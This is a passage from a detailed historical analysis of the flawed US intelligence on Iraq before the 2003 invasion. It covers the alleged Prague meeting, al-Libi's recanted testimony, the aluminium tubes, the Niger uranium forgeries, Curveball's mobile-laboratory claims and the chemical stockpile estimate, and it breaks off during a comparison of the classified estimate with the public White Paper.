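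### The alleged meeting in Prague

According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, the CIA had two leads that might have tied Iraqi officials to the hijackers. One concerned Ahmad Hikmat Shakir al-Azzawi, an Iraqi whose job was to meet Arab visitors at Kuala Lumpur airport. He had got the job through an Iraqi embassy employee who was allegedly a former intelligence officer. In January 2000 Shakir met the future hijacker Khalid al-Mihdhar at the airport and shared a taxi with him to a hotel. After Shakir was captured in 2002, a foreign intelligence service working with the CIA reported that he had no connection to al-Qaeda or Iraqi intelligence.

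The other lead, the meeting in Prague, came from a single informant. In the autumn of 2001 the Czech intelligence service told the CIA that Mohamed Atta, the leader of the hijackers, had met Ahmed al-Ani, Iraq's intelligence chief in Prague, that April. The CIA could confirm that Atta had visited Prague in December 1994 and June 2000, but could not confirm a visit in 2001.

In July 2002, DIA analysts reviewed the weaknesses in the story of the meeting. The informant had identified Atta only after his picture was widely shown in the news, about five months after the supposed meeting. The Czechs were already watching al-Ani, so it was odd that the informant had not reported the contact at the time. No photograph, immigration record or other document put Atta in the country. The analysts thought the available information could neither prove nor disprove the story. CIA analysts wrote in September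 that some evidence supported it and some cast doubt on it, and by January 2003 they were "increasingly skeptical".

Cheney was much more confident at first. On 9 December 2001 he told a television interviewer that Atta's trip was "pretty well confirmed". On 8 September 2002 he called the meeting "unconfirmed at this point", but in June 2004 he was still raising the possibility that it had taken place.

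Al-Ani told the FBI that month that he had never heard of Atta until he saw his face on the news. The FBI had also found that Atta checked out of a hotel and cashed a cheque in Virginia Beach on 4 April 2001, then rented an apartment in Florida on 11 April. Between 6 and 17 April, someone used a mobile phone registered to him to call numbers in Florida. These records do not show where Atta was around 9 April, the date of the alleged meeting, and the FBI called a trip to Prague extremely unlikely rather than impossible. The Senate committee concluded that the meeting never happened.

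### Ibn al-Shaykh al-Libi

Most of the case that Iraq gave al-Qaeda weapons training came from one prisoner, Ibn al-Shaykh al-Libi, a Libyan who had trained fighters for al-Qaeda. He was captured in Pakistan and was in American custody by early 2002. He told interrogators that Iraq had agreed to train two al-Qaeda associates in chemical or biological weapons, beginning in December 2000.

The DIA doubted al-Libi almost at once. On 22 February 2002 its analysts pointed out that he could not name the Iraqis involved, the materials or the place, and judged it "more likely this individual is intentionally misleading the debriefers". They added that Saddam was wary of Islamic revolutionaries and unlikely to help a group he could not control. *Report Warned Bush Team About Intelligence Doubts*, a New York Times article copied on the website of the Turkish station Açık Radyo, explains that a summary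 of this type would have been available to the White House and the CIA, though this does not show that Bush or Cheney read it. In July, however, DIA analysts called al-Libi's story plausible, while still noting the missing details, and in September the agency cleared a CIA paper that repeated it.

The CIA's claim about the training weakened over time. In June 2002 its analysts wrote, without qualification, that Iraq had "provided" it. In September they added that al-Libi did not know the results. In January 2003 they wrote only that Iraq had agreed to provide the training. The two trainees had never come back, so al-Libi could not know whether any training took place, but the analysts still called his account credible.

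The claim became firmer in public. On 7 October 2002 Bush said that Iraq had "trained Al Qaeda members in bomb making and poisons and deadly gases", a sentence quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Lying with intelligence*. Tenet, the CIA director, had warned senators in a closed hearing that September that details about training were second-hand or came from sources of varying reliability. At an open hearing on 11 February 2003, six days after Colin Powell had used al-Libi's story at the United Nations, Tenet left that warning out. He was making the same claim to the public as the White House, without the caveats his own analysts had written, so the White House was not simply overriding the intelligence agencies.

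Al-Libi withdrew the story in January 2004. He said he had begun inventing things in American custody, after interrogators threatened to hand him to another country and left him on a cold floor for 15 minutes. The Americans then handed him to a government that journalists have identified as Egypt's. He said his captors there shut him in a box about 50 centimetres square for some 17 hours, then punched him for 15 minutes, until he made up a story about al-Qaeda members going to Iraq to learn about nuclear weapons. He said that when they asked about biological weapons, he could not make up a story because he did not know what the term meant. That government denies using any pressure.

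*Understanding al-Libi*, in the Washington Examiner, argues that torture explains only half of al-Libi's behaviour. The dates partly support this, since the DIA suspected in February 2002 that he was telling his questioners whatever would keep them interested. The CIA came to believe that he had made up the story, although an officer told the committee that the agency could not determine which parts of his original statements or his retraction were true. Nobody found other evidence of the training.

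### Abu Musab al-Zarqawi

Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, a Jordanian militant, arrived in Baghdad under a false name in May 2002, possibly for medical treatment. Other fighters linked to al-Qaeda had joined Ansar al-Islam, a local Islamist group, in the Kurdish north-east, which Saddam had not controlled since 1991. The CIA believed they were making poisons there.

A foreign government had told Baghdad that Zarqawi was in the country, and the Iraqis replied that they could not find him. CIA analysts doubted that a police state could fail to find him and suspected that Saddam at least tolerated his presence, but they wrote that they were uncertain how complicit Baghdad was. Their doubt was reasonable given what they knew, but they overestimated Saddam's security services.

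Captured files showed that Iraqi intelligence had set up a special committee to find Zarqawi but had failed to catch him. Iraqi officials also regarded Ansar al-Islam as a threat and tried to spy on it. In April 2003 the CIA learned from a senior al-Qaeda prisoner that Zarqawi had turned down several attempts by bin Laden to recruit him. In 2005 the agency concluded that Saddam's government had no relationship with Zarqawi and had not harboured him or turned a blind eye to him.

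One episode fits this conclusion badly. In early 2003 the Iraqis arrested Abu Yasim Sayyem, a suspect in the murder of an American diplomat in Jordan, which the CIA linked to Zarqawi. Saddam ordered his release. A former Iraqi intelligence officer thought Saddam expected Sayyem to fight the Americans when they invaded. If the officer was right, Saddam was willing to use such men once war was close, but that does not show he had worked with them before.

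Bush kept citing Zarqawi well after the invasion. In June 2004 he called Zarqawi "the best evidence of connection" to al-Qaeda (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2006), and he was still asserting a link in August 2006 (The Washington Times, 2006), about ten months after the CIA's conclusion.

### Feith's office and the Inspector General

Pentagon officials thought the analysts were too timid. After the attacks, Feith's policy office set up a small team, the Policy Counterterrorism Evaluation Group, to look for links between terrorist organisations and governments. Its members and other Feith staff reread the raw reports, which are individual informants' claims that analysts have not yet weighed against other evidence. They were looking for the connection Rumsfeld had asked about on the afternoon of the attacks.

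Feith's staff objected to the CIA's method. They said its analysts assumed that a secular dictator would never cooperate with religious extremists, played down reports that suggested otherwise, and demanded the kind of proof a court would require. In the summer of 2002 they wrote a critique of the *Murky Relationship* paper. The DoD Inspector General's *Text Version of DOD IG Report on the Office of Special Plans* (2007) confirms that Feith sent Rumsfeld and Wolfowitz this critique, which advised that the CIA's interpretation "ought to be ignored".

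The staff then gave three versions of a briefing, one to Rumsfeld, one to Tenet, and one in September 2002 to Stephen Hadley, the deputy national security adviser, and Lewis Libby, Cheney's chief of staff. At the White House, they called the relationship between Iraq and al-Qaeda "mature" and "symbiotic", listed the Prague meeting as a "known contact", and said there were "fundamental problems" with the agencies' work. Tenet did not know about the White House briefing, so the CIA had no chance to answer it.

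On 9 February 2007 Thomas Gimble, the Defense Department's acting Inspector General, reported to the Senate Armed Services Committee on the intelligence work of Feith's staff. His office had interviewed more than 70 people. The committee's transcript, *Briefing on the Department of Defense Inspector General's Report* (2008), records his finding that the work was "inappropriate", though neither illegal nor unauthorised. He found that Feith's staff had produced their own intelligence assessments without clearly showing that they departed from the consensus of the agencies, and that the underlying reports only partly supported their conclusions. Gimble also cleared Feith of misleading Congress. Senator Carl Levin, a Democrat, called the report a "devastating condemnation". Senator James Inhofe, a Republican, said nobody could read it that way.

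In *It was right to ask tough questions about CIA*, Feith answered that policymakers should be free to challenge analysts, whose record on Iraqi weapons had just proved disastrous. He said the briefing differed from the consensus because it was a critique of an intelligence product. He also noted the Senate intelligence committee's 2004 finding that his staff's questions had improved the CIA's work by sending analysts back to reports they had missed. Gimble had admitted that he did not judge which side was right about Iraq and al-Qaeda.

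Feith's general argument is the stronger one. If officials could never question a consensus, nobody would have corrected the estimates of Iraq's weapons, and disagreeing with the agencies is a poor test of whether work is improper. But his defence does not apply to the White House briefing. His staff could have told Hadley and Libby that the CIA had dismissed the Prague report too quickly. Instead, they said the contact was known, although the DIA had written weeks earlier that nobody could prove it, and the people who would have objected were not there.

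### How the speeches joined the claims

Bush put all this together in Cincinnati on 7 October 2002. In a few consecutive sentences he mentioned a decade of high-level contacts between Iraq and al-Qaeda, a "very senior al Qaeda leader" treated in Baghdad (Zarqawi, whom he did not name), and the training in poisons. He then said that Saddam's government had "gleefully celebrated" the 11 September attacks, and warned that Iraq could decide "on any given day" to give terrorists a biological or chemical weapon. Bush had moved from a working relationship to the attacks and then to a future danger, but all he had said about Iraq and the attacks was that Saddam's government was pleased by them.

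In the same speech, Bush called terrorist cells and outlaw regimes with WMD "different faces of the same evil". In *Framing the Issues*, Bruns (2004) reports this as a remark about Iraq and the 11 September attacks. Bush's words were more general, but it is easy to see how listeners took them that way.

On 28 January 2003, Bush asked Americans to imagine the 19 hijackers with other weapons, "this time armed by Saddam Hussein". Read literally, "this time" implies that Saddam had not armed them before, but the sentence still associated him with an attack that everyone remembered. On 17 March, two days before the invasion, Bush warned that terrorists might use chemical, biological "or, one day, nuclear weapons" from Iraq.

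Bush's speeches asserted as fact that Iraq had a working relationship with al-Qaeda, on mostly weak evidence, and left the audience to connect it with the 11 September attacks, as many people did. Cheney came closest to alleging that Iraq took part in the attacks, but he claimed only a meeting. Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, overstates what Bush said by listing Iraqi help with the attacks among the administration's main arguments for war.

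The agencies also saw the future danger differently from Bush. On the day of the Cincinnati speech, the CIA released a letter to the Senate committee giving some of its judgements on Iraq. Its analysts thought Saddam was, for now, holding back from terrorist attacks on the United States because he feared giving Washington a stronger reason for war. He might take the "extreme step" of helping Islamist terrorists if he believed an American attack was about to finish him. The analysts had low confidence in their ability to predict when he would use weapons of mass destruction, so Bush could fairly say that the risk existed, but they thought an invasion was the most likely trigger.

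Tenet then issued a statement denying any inconsistency between the letter and the president's speech. He told the committee in July 2006 that policymakers had wanted him to say something like that, and that issuing the statement had been "the wrong thing to do". Soon afterwards he wrote to the senators to explain that he had been wrong to enter a public debate but still saw no inconsistency.

On 17 September 2003, six months after the invasion, Bush told reporters "we've had no evidence" that Saddam was involved in the 9/11 attacks.

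## The weapons intelligence of 2002

Bush's warning that Saddam might arm terrorists depended on Saddam having weapons to give them. The intelligence agencies were much more confident that he had weapons than that he had links to al-Qaeda, and they were almost entirely wrong about the weapons.

### Three weeks to write an estimate

In early September 2002 Congress was preparing to debate a war, and the agencies had never written a National Intelligence Estimate devoted to Iraq's WMD. According to *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, a chapter of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004), they had last produced a full joint assessment in December 2000. Several members of the committee asked for an estimate, and Tenet ordered one on 12 September. The National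 Intelligence Council sent out a draft on 23 September, assembled largely from papers the agencies had already issued. Analysts reviewed it together in a single day, 25 September, and the agency heads approved the final text on 1 October.

The three-week rush left little time for outside experts to read the draft or for analysts to go back to the original reports. But it does not explain the main errors, because the CIA had held its view of Iraq's aluminium tubes for more than a year, and reports of mobile germ laboratories had been circulating since 2000. The rush put several shaky judgements into one authoritative document just before Congress voted.

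Few outsiders have read the full 2002 National Intelligence Estimate (NIE). The CIA released a 93-page copy in June 2004, but only 14 of the pages had text, according to the National Security Archive. The key judgements at the front have been public since July 2003, and they include many qualifications that were missing from the version issued to the public in October 2002. The Parliament of Australia's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document* marks the missing words.

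In the *Key Judgments [from October 2002 NIE]* (2002), the agencies wrote that Iraq "has chemical and biological weapons". Most of them also judged that it was rebuilding its nuclear programme and would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade, though not before 2007 unless it obtained weapons-grade material abroad. They expressed high confidence about the chemical and biological weapons and moderate confidence about the nuclear programme. On the same page they admitted that they lacked "specific information on many key aspects" of these programmes, which is hard to reconcile with their high confidence.

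The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence later compared the estimate with the reports its writers had used. *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (Kerr, 2004) quotes the committee's verdict that the main judgements "either overstated, or were not supported by, the underlying intelligence reporting". The committee's staff interviewed more than 200 people and tried to judge the prewar evidence before considering what searchers had found in Iraq. Those searchers belonged to the Iraq Survey Group, a CIA-directed team that spent more than a year examining Iraqi sites and documents and questioning Iraqi scientists. The group published its main report in autumn 2004.

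### The aluminium tubes

In early 2001 the CIA learned that Iraq was trying to buy large numbers of tubes made of 7075-T6, a very strong aluminium alloy. Each tube was 81 millimetres across and 900 millimetres long, with walls 3.3 millimetres thick. Officials abroad seized a shipment bound for Iraq, so American engineers could examine the tubes.

The CIA thought the aluminium tubes Iraq tried to buy were parts for gas centrifuges. Natural uranium is almost all uranium-238, but a bomb needs a high proportion of the lighter uranium-235. A centrifuge spins uranium gas inside a tube, called a rotor, at tens of thousands of revolutions a minute. The heavier molecules drift towards the wall, leaving the gas near the middle slightly richer in uranium-235. Because each machine enriches the gas so little, engineers pass it through thousands of them in turn. The rotor must be strong enough not to fly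 apart, and the alloy Iraq wanted was strong enough to be a candidate.

CIA analysts had other reasons to think the tubes were for centrifuges. The tubes were close in size to the rotors of an early design by the engineer Gernot Zippe. Before 1991 Iraq had experimented with aluminium rotors whose walls were also more than 3 millimetres thick. Iraq was demanding very precise manufacture and paying up to $17.50 a tube, which seemed too much for an expendable rocket. The analysts knew that better centrifuges existed, but they expected Iraq to build aluminium ones because it had built no other kind without extensive foreign help.

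The government's real centrifuge experts, at the Energy Department, disagreed. Its Oak Ridge laboratory found that the tubes could enrich uranium, but badly. A carbon-fibre prototype that Iraq had built with German help before 1991 had four or five times the capacity. With the tubes, Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 machines to make one bomb a year. It was trying to buy enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000 machines, and no country seeking a bomb in secret had ever run so many. The tube walls were also too thick, and thinning them would have wasted the precision Iraq had insisted on. As for the price, an American manufacturer quoted the department $19.27 a tube for a less precise version.

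The Energy Department also had a better explanation for the tubes, which was that they were for rockets. Iraq's army used an 81-millimetre rocket, the Nasser 81, which Iraqi engineers had copied from an Italian air-to-ground rocket, the Medusa. In 1996 Iraq had declared to the International Atomic Energy Agency that it made the rocket from 7075-T6 aluminium. The tubes it was now buying matched the older ones exactly, including in wall thickness. The Energy Department had circulated the rocket's dimensions in August 2001.

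Analysts at the National Ground Intelligence Center, the US Army's specialists in conventional weapons, nevertheless called it "highly unlikely" that the tubes were for rockets. They thought the walls were too thick and the alloy and precision more than a rocket needed. The centre's two main rocket analysts later said they had not known the dimensions of the Nasser 81 rocket. At least 14 countries, among them Russia and Switzerland, were making rockets from the same alloy. The CIA took the centre's opinion as expert support for its own view that the tubes were for centrifuges. A CIA officer suggested obtaining the specifications of the Medusa rocket, but the agency turned him down in early September 2002 because it had already reached its conclusion.

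At the meeting on the estimate, two more agencies sided with the CIA and the DIA. One specialised in intercepting communications and the other in satellite pictures, so neither had much expertise on centrifuge rotors. But the estimate reported that "most agencies" saw compelling evidence of a revived enrichment programme. Two offices disagreed about the tubes, including the one that employed the government's centrifuge specialists.

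The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research accepted the Energy Department's technical findings on the aluminium tubes and added evidence from Iraq's behaviour. Iraq was buying far more tubes than a centrifuge programme would plausibly need, had tested them in ways that suggested another purpose, and had made little effort to hide the purchases. The bureau thought Saddam still wanted nuclear weapons, but it found the evidence inadequate to show that he had an organised programme to get them. It was the only agency to reject the conclusion that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The Energy Department did not think the tubes were for centrifuges but still accepted that conclusion, citing attempts to buy magnets and balancing machines, the regrouping of nuclear scientists, and the reports about African uranium.

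The Energy Department doubted that the tubes were for a nuclear programme but agreed that Iraq was restarting one. This was a strange position, since the tubes were the strongest evidence anyone had. It also weakened the dissent, because a senator who read about the department's doubts would have seen in the same sentence that it agreed about the programme.

The agencies kept arguing about the tubes after October. In January 2003 the CIA's contractors spun some of them and reported results suggesting that they were too weak. The contractors then issued a correction, from which the CIA concluded that the tubes could withstand 90,000 revolutions a minute. The Energy Department did not accept the corrected figures.

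The Iraq Survey Group found no design for a centrifuge with an 81-millimetre aluminium rotor, and concluded that Iraq had wanted the tubes for rockets. Iraq also had 500 tons of wider aluminium shafts in stock, which would have suited a centrifuge better, and was using them in its rocket work. The tubes' tight specifications were harder to explain, because in the last months before the war Iraq accepted rougher, locally made tubes for the same rockets, so it had not strictly needed the precision. The investigators' explanation was that the rockets were inaccurate, the head of Iraq's military industries wanted quick results, and his frightened engineers tightened the specifications partly to appear to be doing something.

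### Uranium from Niger

Iraq would also have needed uranium for its centrifuges. In late 2001 and early 2002 a foreign intelligence service gave the CIA three reports about a uranium sale to Iraq by Niger, in West Africa. One report included what the service called the text of an agreement, signed in July 2000, to supply Iraq with 500 tons of yellowcake, a refined form of uranium ore.

Vice President Cheney asked the CIA for more information, and in February 2002 the agency sent Joseph Wilson, a retired ambassador who knew Niger's former officials. A former prime minister told Wilson that he knew of no such contract and would have known if one existed. He also remembered meeting an Iraqi delegation in June 1999 that wanted to talk about "expanding commercial relations". He took this to mean yellowcake sales and let the subject drop because of the UN sanctions. An analyst could use this conversation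 to argue that there had been no sale, or that Iraq had been interested in one.

In the body of the estimate, the agencies wrote that Iraq had begun "vigorously trying to procure uranium ore and yellowcake". They cited the report about Niger, mentioned Somalia and possibly the Congo, and said they could not confirm that Iraq had obtained anything. They left the subject out of the key judgements, and only the Energy Department gave it much weight. In an annex on page 84, the State Department's analysts called the African claims "highly dubious".

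The claim that Iraq was trying to buy uranium had a weakness regardless of how reliable its sources were. Iraq already had about 500 tons of yellowcake and low-enriched uranium at its Tuwaitha site, which international inspectors checked once a year. It had reason to buy more only if it wanted a supply the inspectors did not know about. That was possible, but another 500 tons would have been hard to hide.

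On 9 October 2002 an Italian journalist gave the American embassy in Rome a set of documents about the supposed deal. The State Department passed them to CIA officers, who did not keep copies or send any to headquarters. The State Department's analysts warned other agencies that month that they doubted the papers were genuine, but the CIA's weapons analysts did not obtain copies for several months. In January 2003 they still cited Iraqi attempts to buy African uranium in an answer to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and they did not mention the State Department's doubts. Bush repeated the African claim in his State of the Union address on 28 January and attributed it to the British government.

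When the International Atomic Energy Agency received the documents, its staff saw at once that they were forgeries. The letterheads were wrong, the signatures were false, and officials had the wrong titles. One paper referred to a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. The CIA then looked at the papers, agreed, and withdrew its three original reports in early April, after the invasion had started. The forgeries were crude enough that a competent reader could have recognized them as fakes in October.

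The Iraq Survey Group found no evidence that Iraq had sought uranium abroad after 1991. It learned of two contacts with Niger after 1998. Iraq's ambassador to the Vatican went to Niger to invite its president to Baghdad, and a minister from Niger came to Iraq to buy oil. In 2001 a Ugandan businessman offered uranium, reportedly from the Congo, to the Iraqi embassy in Nairobi, which replied that Iraq did not deal in such materials because of the sanctions. The British government has not withdrawn its statement that Iraq sought African uranium, and an official British review in July 2004 called the statement well founded.

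### Curveball and the mobile laboratories

The agencies judged that Iraq had truck-mounted plants for growing germs, which could evade inspectors and within three to six months produce as much as Iraq had made before the 1991 war. Nearly all their information about these plants came from one man, an Iraqi chemical engineer codenamed Curveball who had sought asylum in Germany. German intelligence officers questioned him and sent summaries to the DIA, but would not let the Americans interview him, saying he refused to speak to Americans.

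Between January 2000 and September 2001 the DIA circulated almost 100 reports from Curveball. He said that Iraq had several mobile units, that one had begun production as early as 1997, and that he had been present at an accident in 1998 that killed 12 workers. His story was plausible. UN inspectors had supervised the destruction of Iraq's main germ-weapons factory in 1996, so a government that wanted to continue might well have made its equipment mobile. The inspectors had also found Iraqi military papers that discussed "mobile fermentation". Curveball gave a great deal of technical detail, and American contractors confirmed that a plant built to his description would work.

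None of this showed that he was telling the truth. The DIA's collectors saw their job as passing on his reports and left analysts to judge whether he was credible. Analysts could tell whether his account was consistent and technically possible, but not whether he had worked where he said he had. When they called him "credible" in the estimate, they meant roughly that the design he described was feasible, but most readers would have thought that someone had vetted him.

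US intelligence agencies made stronger claims about Iraq's biological weapons over time while relying on the same source. In December 2000 they wrote that credible reporting "from a single source" suggested Iraq had produced biological agents, but that they could not confirm it. In October 2001 CIA analysts judged that Iraq was continuing to produce at least three agents. In September 2002 CIA director George Tenet told senators "we know" that Iraq had the mobile production units. The National Intelligence Estimate that followed stated with high confidence that Iraq had biological weapons.

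The CIA had reasons for caution before then. In May 2000 an American official met Curveball briefly for a medical check on whether he had been exposed to germ agents. The results were inconclusive, but the official noticed that Curveball was badly hung over and spoke excellent English, although the Germans had said he spoke none. Early in 2001 the Germans reported that he was "out of control" and that they could not find him. In April 2002 another allied service told the CIA that it was inclined to believe much of his reporting, but that some of his behaviour was typical of people who make things up. Satellite pictures from 2001 showed a wall across the route he said the trucks used at one site. Analysts suggested that the Iraqis might have put it up temporarily to deceive the satellites.

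The agencies attributed the judgement on mobile plants to several sources. Besides Curveball there were three, each of whom had supplied a single report. One was an asylum seeker who withdrew his story in October 2003. Another came to the DIA through the Iraqi National Congress, Chalabi's exile organisation. The DIA warned other agencies in May 2002 that this man was a fabricator, but it did not recall his report, and analysts were using it again by July. The third described fermenters on trucks and railway cars. Investigators found no evidence that the Iraqi National Congress had coached Curveball.

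More serious doubts arose around the time the estimate appeared. The head of the CIA division that dealt with German intelligence later said that he had lunch with a German officer in late September or early October 2002. By his account, the officer told him that Curveball had suffered a nervous breakdown and might be a fabricator, and that German intelligence would deny having said so. At a meeting on 19 December, one of the division chief's subordinates argued with a CIA weapons analyst over whether anyone should rely on Curveball. The official who had called the meeting regarded the analyst as the expert on the case, and her view prevailed.

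Curveball's claims went into Colin Powell's speech at the United Nations on 5 February 2003. The division chief said he had warned Tenet and Tenet's deputy, John McLaughlin, in the days before the speech. Both men denied this, and McLaughlin said he would never have allowed the material to stay in if he had heard such a warning. Nobody has resolved the conflict between these accounts. The surviving messages show that on 27 January CIA officers in Germany told headquarters that no one had been able to verify Curveball's information, and urged serious thought before using it. They also show that the doubts became milder when people wrote them down and passed them to their superiors.

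After the invasion, CIA analysts went to Iraq to confirm Curveball's story. His former supervisors said he had lost his job in 1995, the year he claimed the mobile programme had begun, and travel records showed that he was abroad at the time of the 1998 accident. The men he had named as the designers of the plants had never heard of him. Soldiers found two trailers that the CIA at first called probable germ plants, but the Iraq Survey Group concluded that they almost certainly made hydrogen. In March 2004 the Germans finally let the CIA question Curveball, and he could not explain the wall. The CIA withdrew his reports in May. In 2011 Curveball, whose real name is Rafid al-Janabi, publicly admitted that he had invented the story.

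### Tanker trucks and the chemical stockpile

As late as 2001 the agencies had no evidence that Iraq was making chemical weapons in quantity. They estimated that it had between 10 and 100 tons of chemical agents, mainly by comparing what Iraq said it had made and used with what UN inspectors could account for. In July 1998 inspectors found an Iraqi air force document which suggested that Iraq had fired fewer chemical shells and bombs against Iran in the 1980s than it had declared, so it might have had more left over. But a gap in the accounts could also have come from poor record-keeping, or from weapons destroyed without proper papers.

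In the October 2002 estimate, the agencies wrote that Iraq had restarted production of chemical weapons agents and "probably" had at least 100 tons and perhaps 500, much of it made in the past year. In the same sentence they admitted having "little specific information" about the stockpile. The lower figure came from the old accounting of Iraq's stocks, and the upper figure was a guess about how much Iraq had needed and been able to store before 1991. The agencies based the claim about new production mainly on satellite pictures of trucks.

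The pictures showed trucks moving goods in and out of Iraqi ammunition depots, about 11 of which caught the analysts' attention. Some of the trucks were distinctive tankers that analysts called "Samarra-type" trucks. Tankers of this type had regularly accompanied chemical weapons in the late 1980s and during the 1991 war. Analysts inferred from the tankers, unusual security and freshly scraped soil that the shipments were chemical. Because there were so many shipments, they concluded that Iraq had already sent chemical weapons to its army. They thought Iraq could not have done that without making more, and that it must have made them in the past year because the trucks had appeared in that time.

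Every step in this argument assumed that the tankers carried what similar tankers had carried more than ten years earlier. An ammunition depot might also need tankers for water or firefighting. If the tankers were there for either reason, the analysts had no grounds for inferring the shipments, the deployment or the production.

Even the increase in truck movements was doubtful. American satellite coverage of suspected Iraqi weapons sites more than doubled in 2001 and 2002, and a large expansion began in March 2002, the month when analysts first noticed the new activity. Some of the depots had not been photographed regularly before then, so analysts had no earlier record for comparison. One of these depots was at the Al Musayyib barracks, which analysts considered among the strongest cases. The analysts did not know how much the coverage had changed, and the people who planned it did not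 make this clear to them.

The intelligence from informants was poor. The agencies rated none of their informants on current chemical production as highly reliable. One, a chemist who had fled Iraq, said the country had combined nuclear, biological and chemical agents in a single weapon. Analysts recognised this as absurd but still used other parts of his account. In another report, an informant said a castor-oil factory could be used to make the nerve agent sarin. Castor beans yield a different poison, ricin. The analysts assumed he had confused the two and that the factory might produce both.

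The Iraq Survey Group concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 and had not resumed production. It investigated 11 suspect sites and inspected in depth the two that had shown the strongest signs of chemical weapons before the war, but found none at either. It did find some old chemical munitions elsewhere, all made before 1991. American imagery analysts reexamined the pictures of Al Musayyib with information from the commanders who had worked there and concluded that the pictures showed ordinary maintenance and supply.

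### The four claims compared

| Claim in the estimate | Main evidence | Dissent or doubts | What the Iraq Survey Group found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq was buying aluminium tubes for centrifuges | Strength, size, precision and price of 81 mm tubes | The Energy Department and the State Department's analysts thought rockets far more likely | The tubes were for 81 mm rockets, and Iraq had not revived its nuclear programme after 1991 |
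| Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa | Three reports from one foreign service, later traced to forged papers | The State Department's analysts called the claim "highly dubious" in an annex | No evidence that Iraq sought uranium abroad after 1991 |
| Iraq had mobile plants for making biological weapons | Almost 100 reports from Curveball and one each from three other people | None in the key judgements, but the CIA had private warnings about Curveball | No mobile plants, and probably no stocks since 1991 or 1992 |
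| Iraq had 100 to 500 tons of chemical agents and was making more | Gaps in Iraq's accounts and satellite pictures of tanker trucks | None in the key judgements beyond an admission of "little specific information" | Iraq destroyed its undeclared weapons in 1991 and had not resumed production |

The agencies were right on one important point, that Iraq was building missiles with ranges beyond the UN limit of 150 kilometres. The investigators also concluded that Saddam hoped to return to chemical weapons, and perhaps to nuclear ones, once sanctions ended. He kept some of the people and equipment that would have made this easier.

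### How weak evidence became confident

Stuart Cohen, acting head of the National Intelligence Council when it issued the estimate, defended it after the invasion. In a statement reproduced by ProCon, he said the council had traced every phrase back to its origins, and that he still believed the judgements had been on "solid ground". His best argument is that only an extraordinary analyst would have concluded in 2002 that Iraq had nothing. Saddam had used chemical weapons, had lied to inspectors for years, and had told only a few close advisers that he had ended some of his weapons programmes. Other countries' intelligence services also believed he had banned weapons.

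That is a good reason to have suspected Iraq, but a much weaker one for high confidence. The agencies could have written that Iraq probably still had some chemical weapons from before 1991, and that they had seen almost no evidence of new production. They would still have been wrong, but Congress would have known it was voting on a suspicion.

Analysts were overconfident partly because they built assumptions on other assumptions. In the chemical case, each step of the inference from tanker trucks to a new stockpile added uncertainty, but analysts did not lower their confidence to match. They also let confidence in one subject raise their confidence in another. Some chemical-weapons analysts had doubted that Iraq had large stocks, and an account of a hidden biological programme from Curveball, an informant in Germany, helped persuade them. A CIA analyst later said that much of the confidence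 in the chemical judgement came from the biological one. The chemical judgement was based largely on photographs of the trucks, but it also depended on Curveball, who had said nothing about them.

Analysts and officials also counted one source several times. Curveball's reports arrived separately over 20 months and went into daily briefings and longer papers, which presented them as the settled view of the agencies. Each new document made the case look stronger, though Curveball had only repeated himself. Similarly, the three reports on Niger came from a single service and were based on the same forgeries.

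Suppose an analyst thinks it equally likely that Iraq has mobile laboratories and that it does not, so the odds are 1 to 1. A report then arrives that is three times as likely to appear if the laboratories exist as if they do not, so the analyst should multiply the odds by three. Three such reports from independent informants would raise the odds to 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 to 1, or about 96 per cent. If all three reports come from one informant, the second and third add nothing, because he would have repeated his story whether or not it was true. The odds then stay at 3 to 1, or 75 per cent. If he would have told the story regardless of the facts, perhaps to gain asylum, even his first report is worthless and the probability should stay at 50 per cent.

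The figures are invented, and real reports often overlap only partly, which would put the answer somewhere between 75 and 96 per cent. An official can calculate this only if the analysts explain how many informants there are. Readers of the estimate saw that the judgement on mobile plants had several sources but were not told that one of them had supplied almost all the information.

Analysts also treated the lack of evidence as a sign of concealment. In one memorandum, CIA officers wrote that "years of fruitless searches" by UN inspectors indicated that the mobile plants were "well hidden". When Iraq said that the tubes were for rockets, analysts called this a cover story and counted it as further evidence of a nuclear purpose. The suspicion was sensible, because Iraq had hidden weapons before. But if an analyst becomes more certain whether Iraq admits or denies something, he learns nothing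 from its answer. CIA nuclear analysts later said that only a very well-placed and reliable informant could have convinced them that Iraq had no programme. Some people did tell American intelligence that Iraq had no weapons, but collectors tended to dismiss them as part of the deception. One informant said that Iraq would never admit to being unarmed, because in the Middle East that would be suicide.

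Much of this came from the agencies' earlier underestimates of Iraq's weapons programmes. In November 1990 they had expected Iraq to need most of the decade to build a nuclear weapon. After the Gulf War, inspectors found a far larger nuclear programme than anyone had described, using several methods of enrichment. The agencies had also thought that Iraq might have produced up to 1,000 litres of biological agents, but in 1995 Iraq admitted to more than 30,000. Analysts were determined not to miss so much again, and by 2002 some feared another surprise like that of 1991.

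## Congress, the press and the inspectors before the invasion

By 1 October 2002, analysts in the State and Energy Departments had put their doubts about the aluminium tubes in writing. They were right, and Congress did not vote on war for another ten days. But their doubts could affect the decision only if people outside the agencies heard about them or found the same problems themselves. Members of Congress, journalists, UN inspectors and the governments on the Security Council all had some chance to do so before the invasion on 20 March 2003.

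### The White Paper

In May 2002 the National Security Council asked the intelligence agencies for an unclassified paper on Iraq's banned weapons. When senators requested a National Intelligence Estimate that September, officials at the National Intelligence Council merged this paper with declassified parts of the estimate. The resulting White Paper was 28 pages long, compared with 90 for the classified estimate. It reached Capitol Hill on 4 October, according to NNBW's *Bush Speech Overstated Iraq Report; al-Qaida Link Wasn't Definite*.

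The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence later compared the two versions. The Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document* quotes several of the differences the committee found.

| Subject | Classified estimate | White Paper |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical production | "We assess that Baghdad has begun renewed production" | "Baghdad has begun renewed production" |
| Chemical stockpile | Probably at least 100 tons and possibly 500, with an admission of "little specific information" | Probably "a few hundred metric tons", with no such admission |
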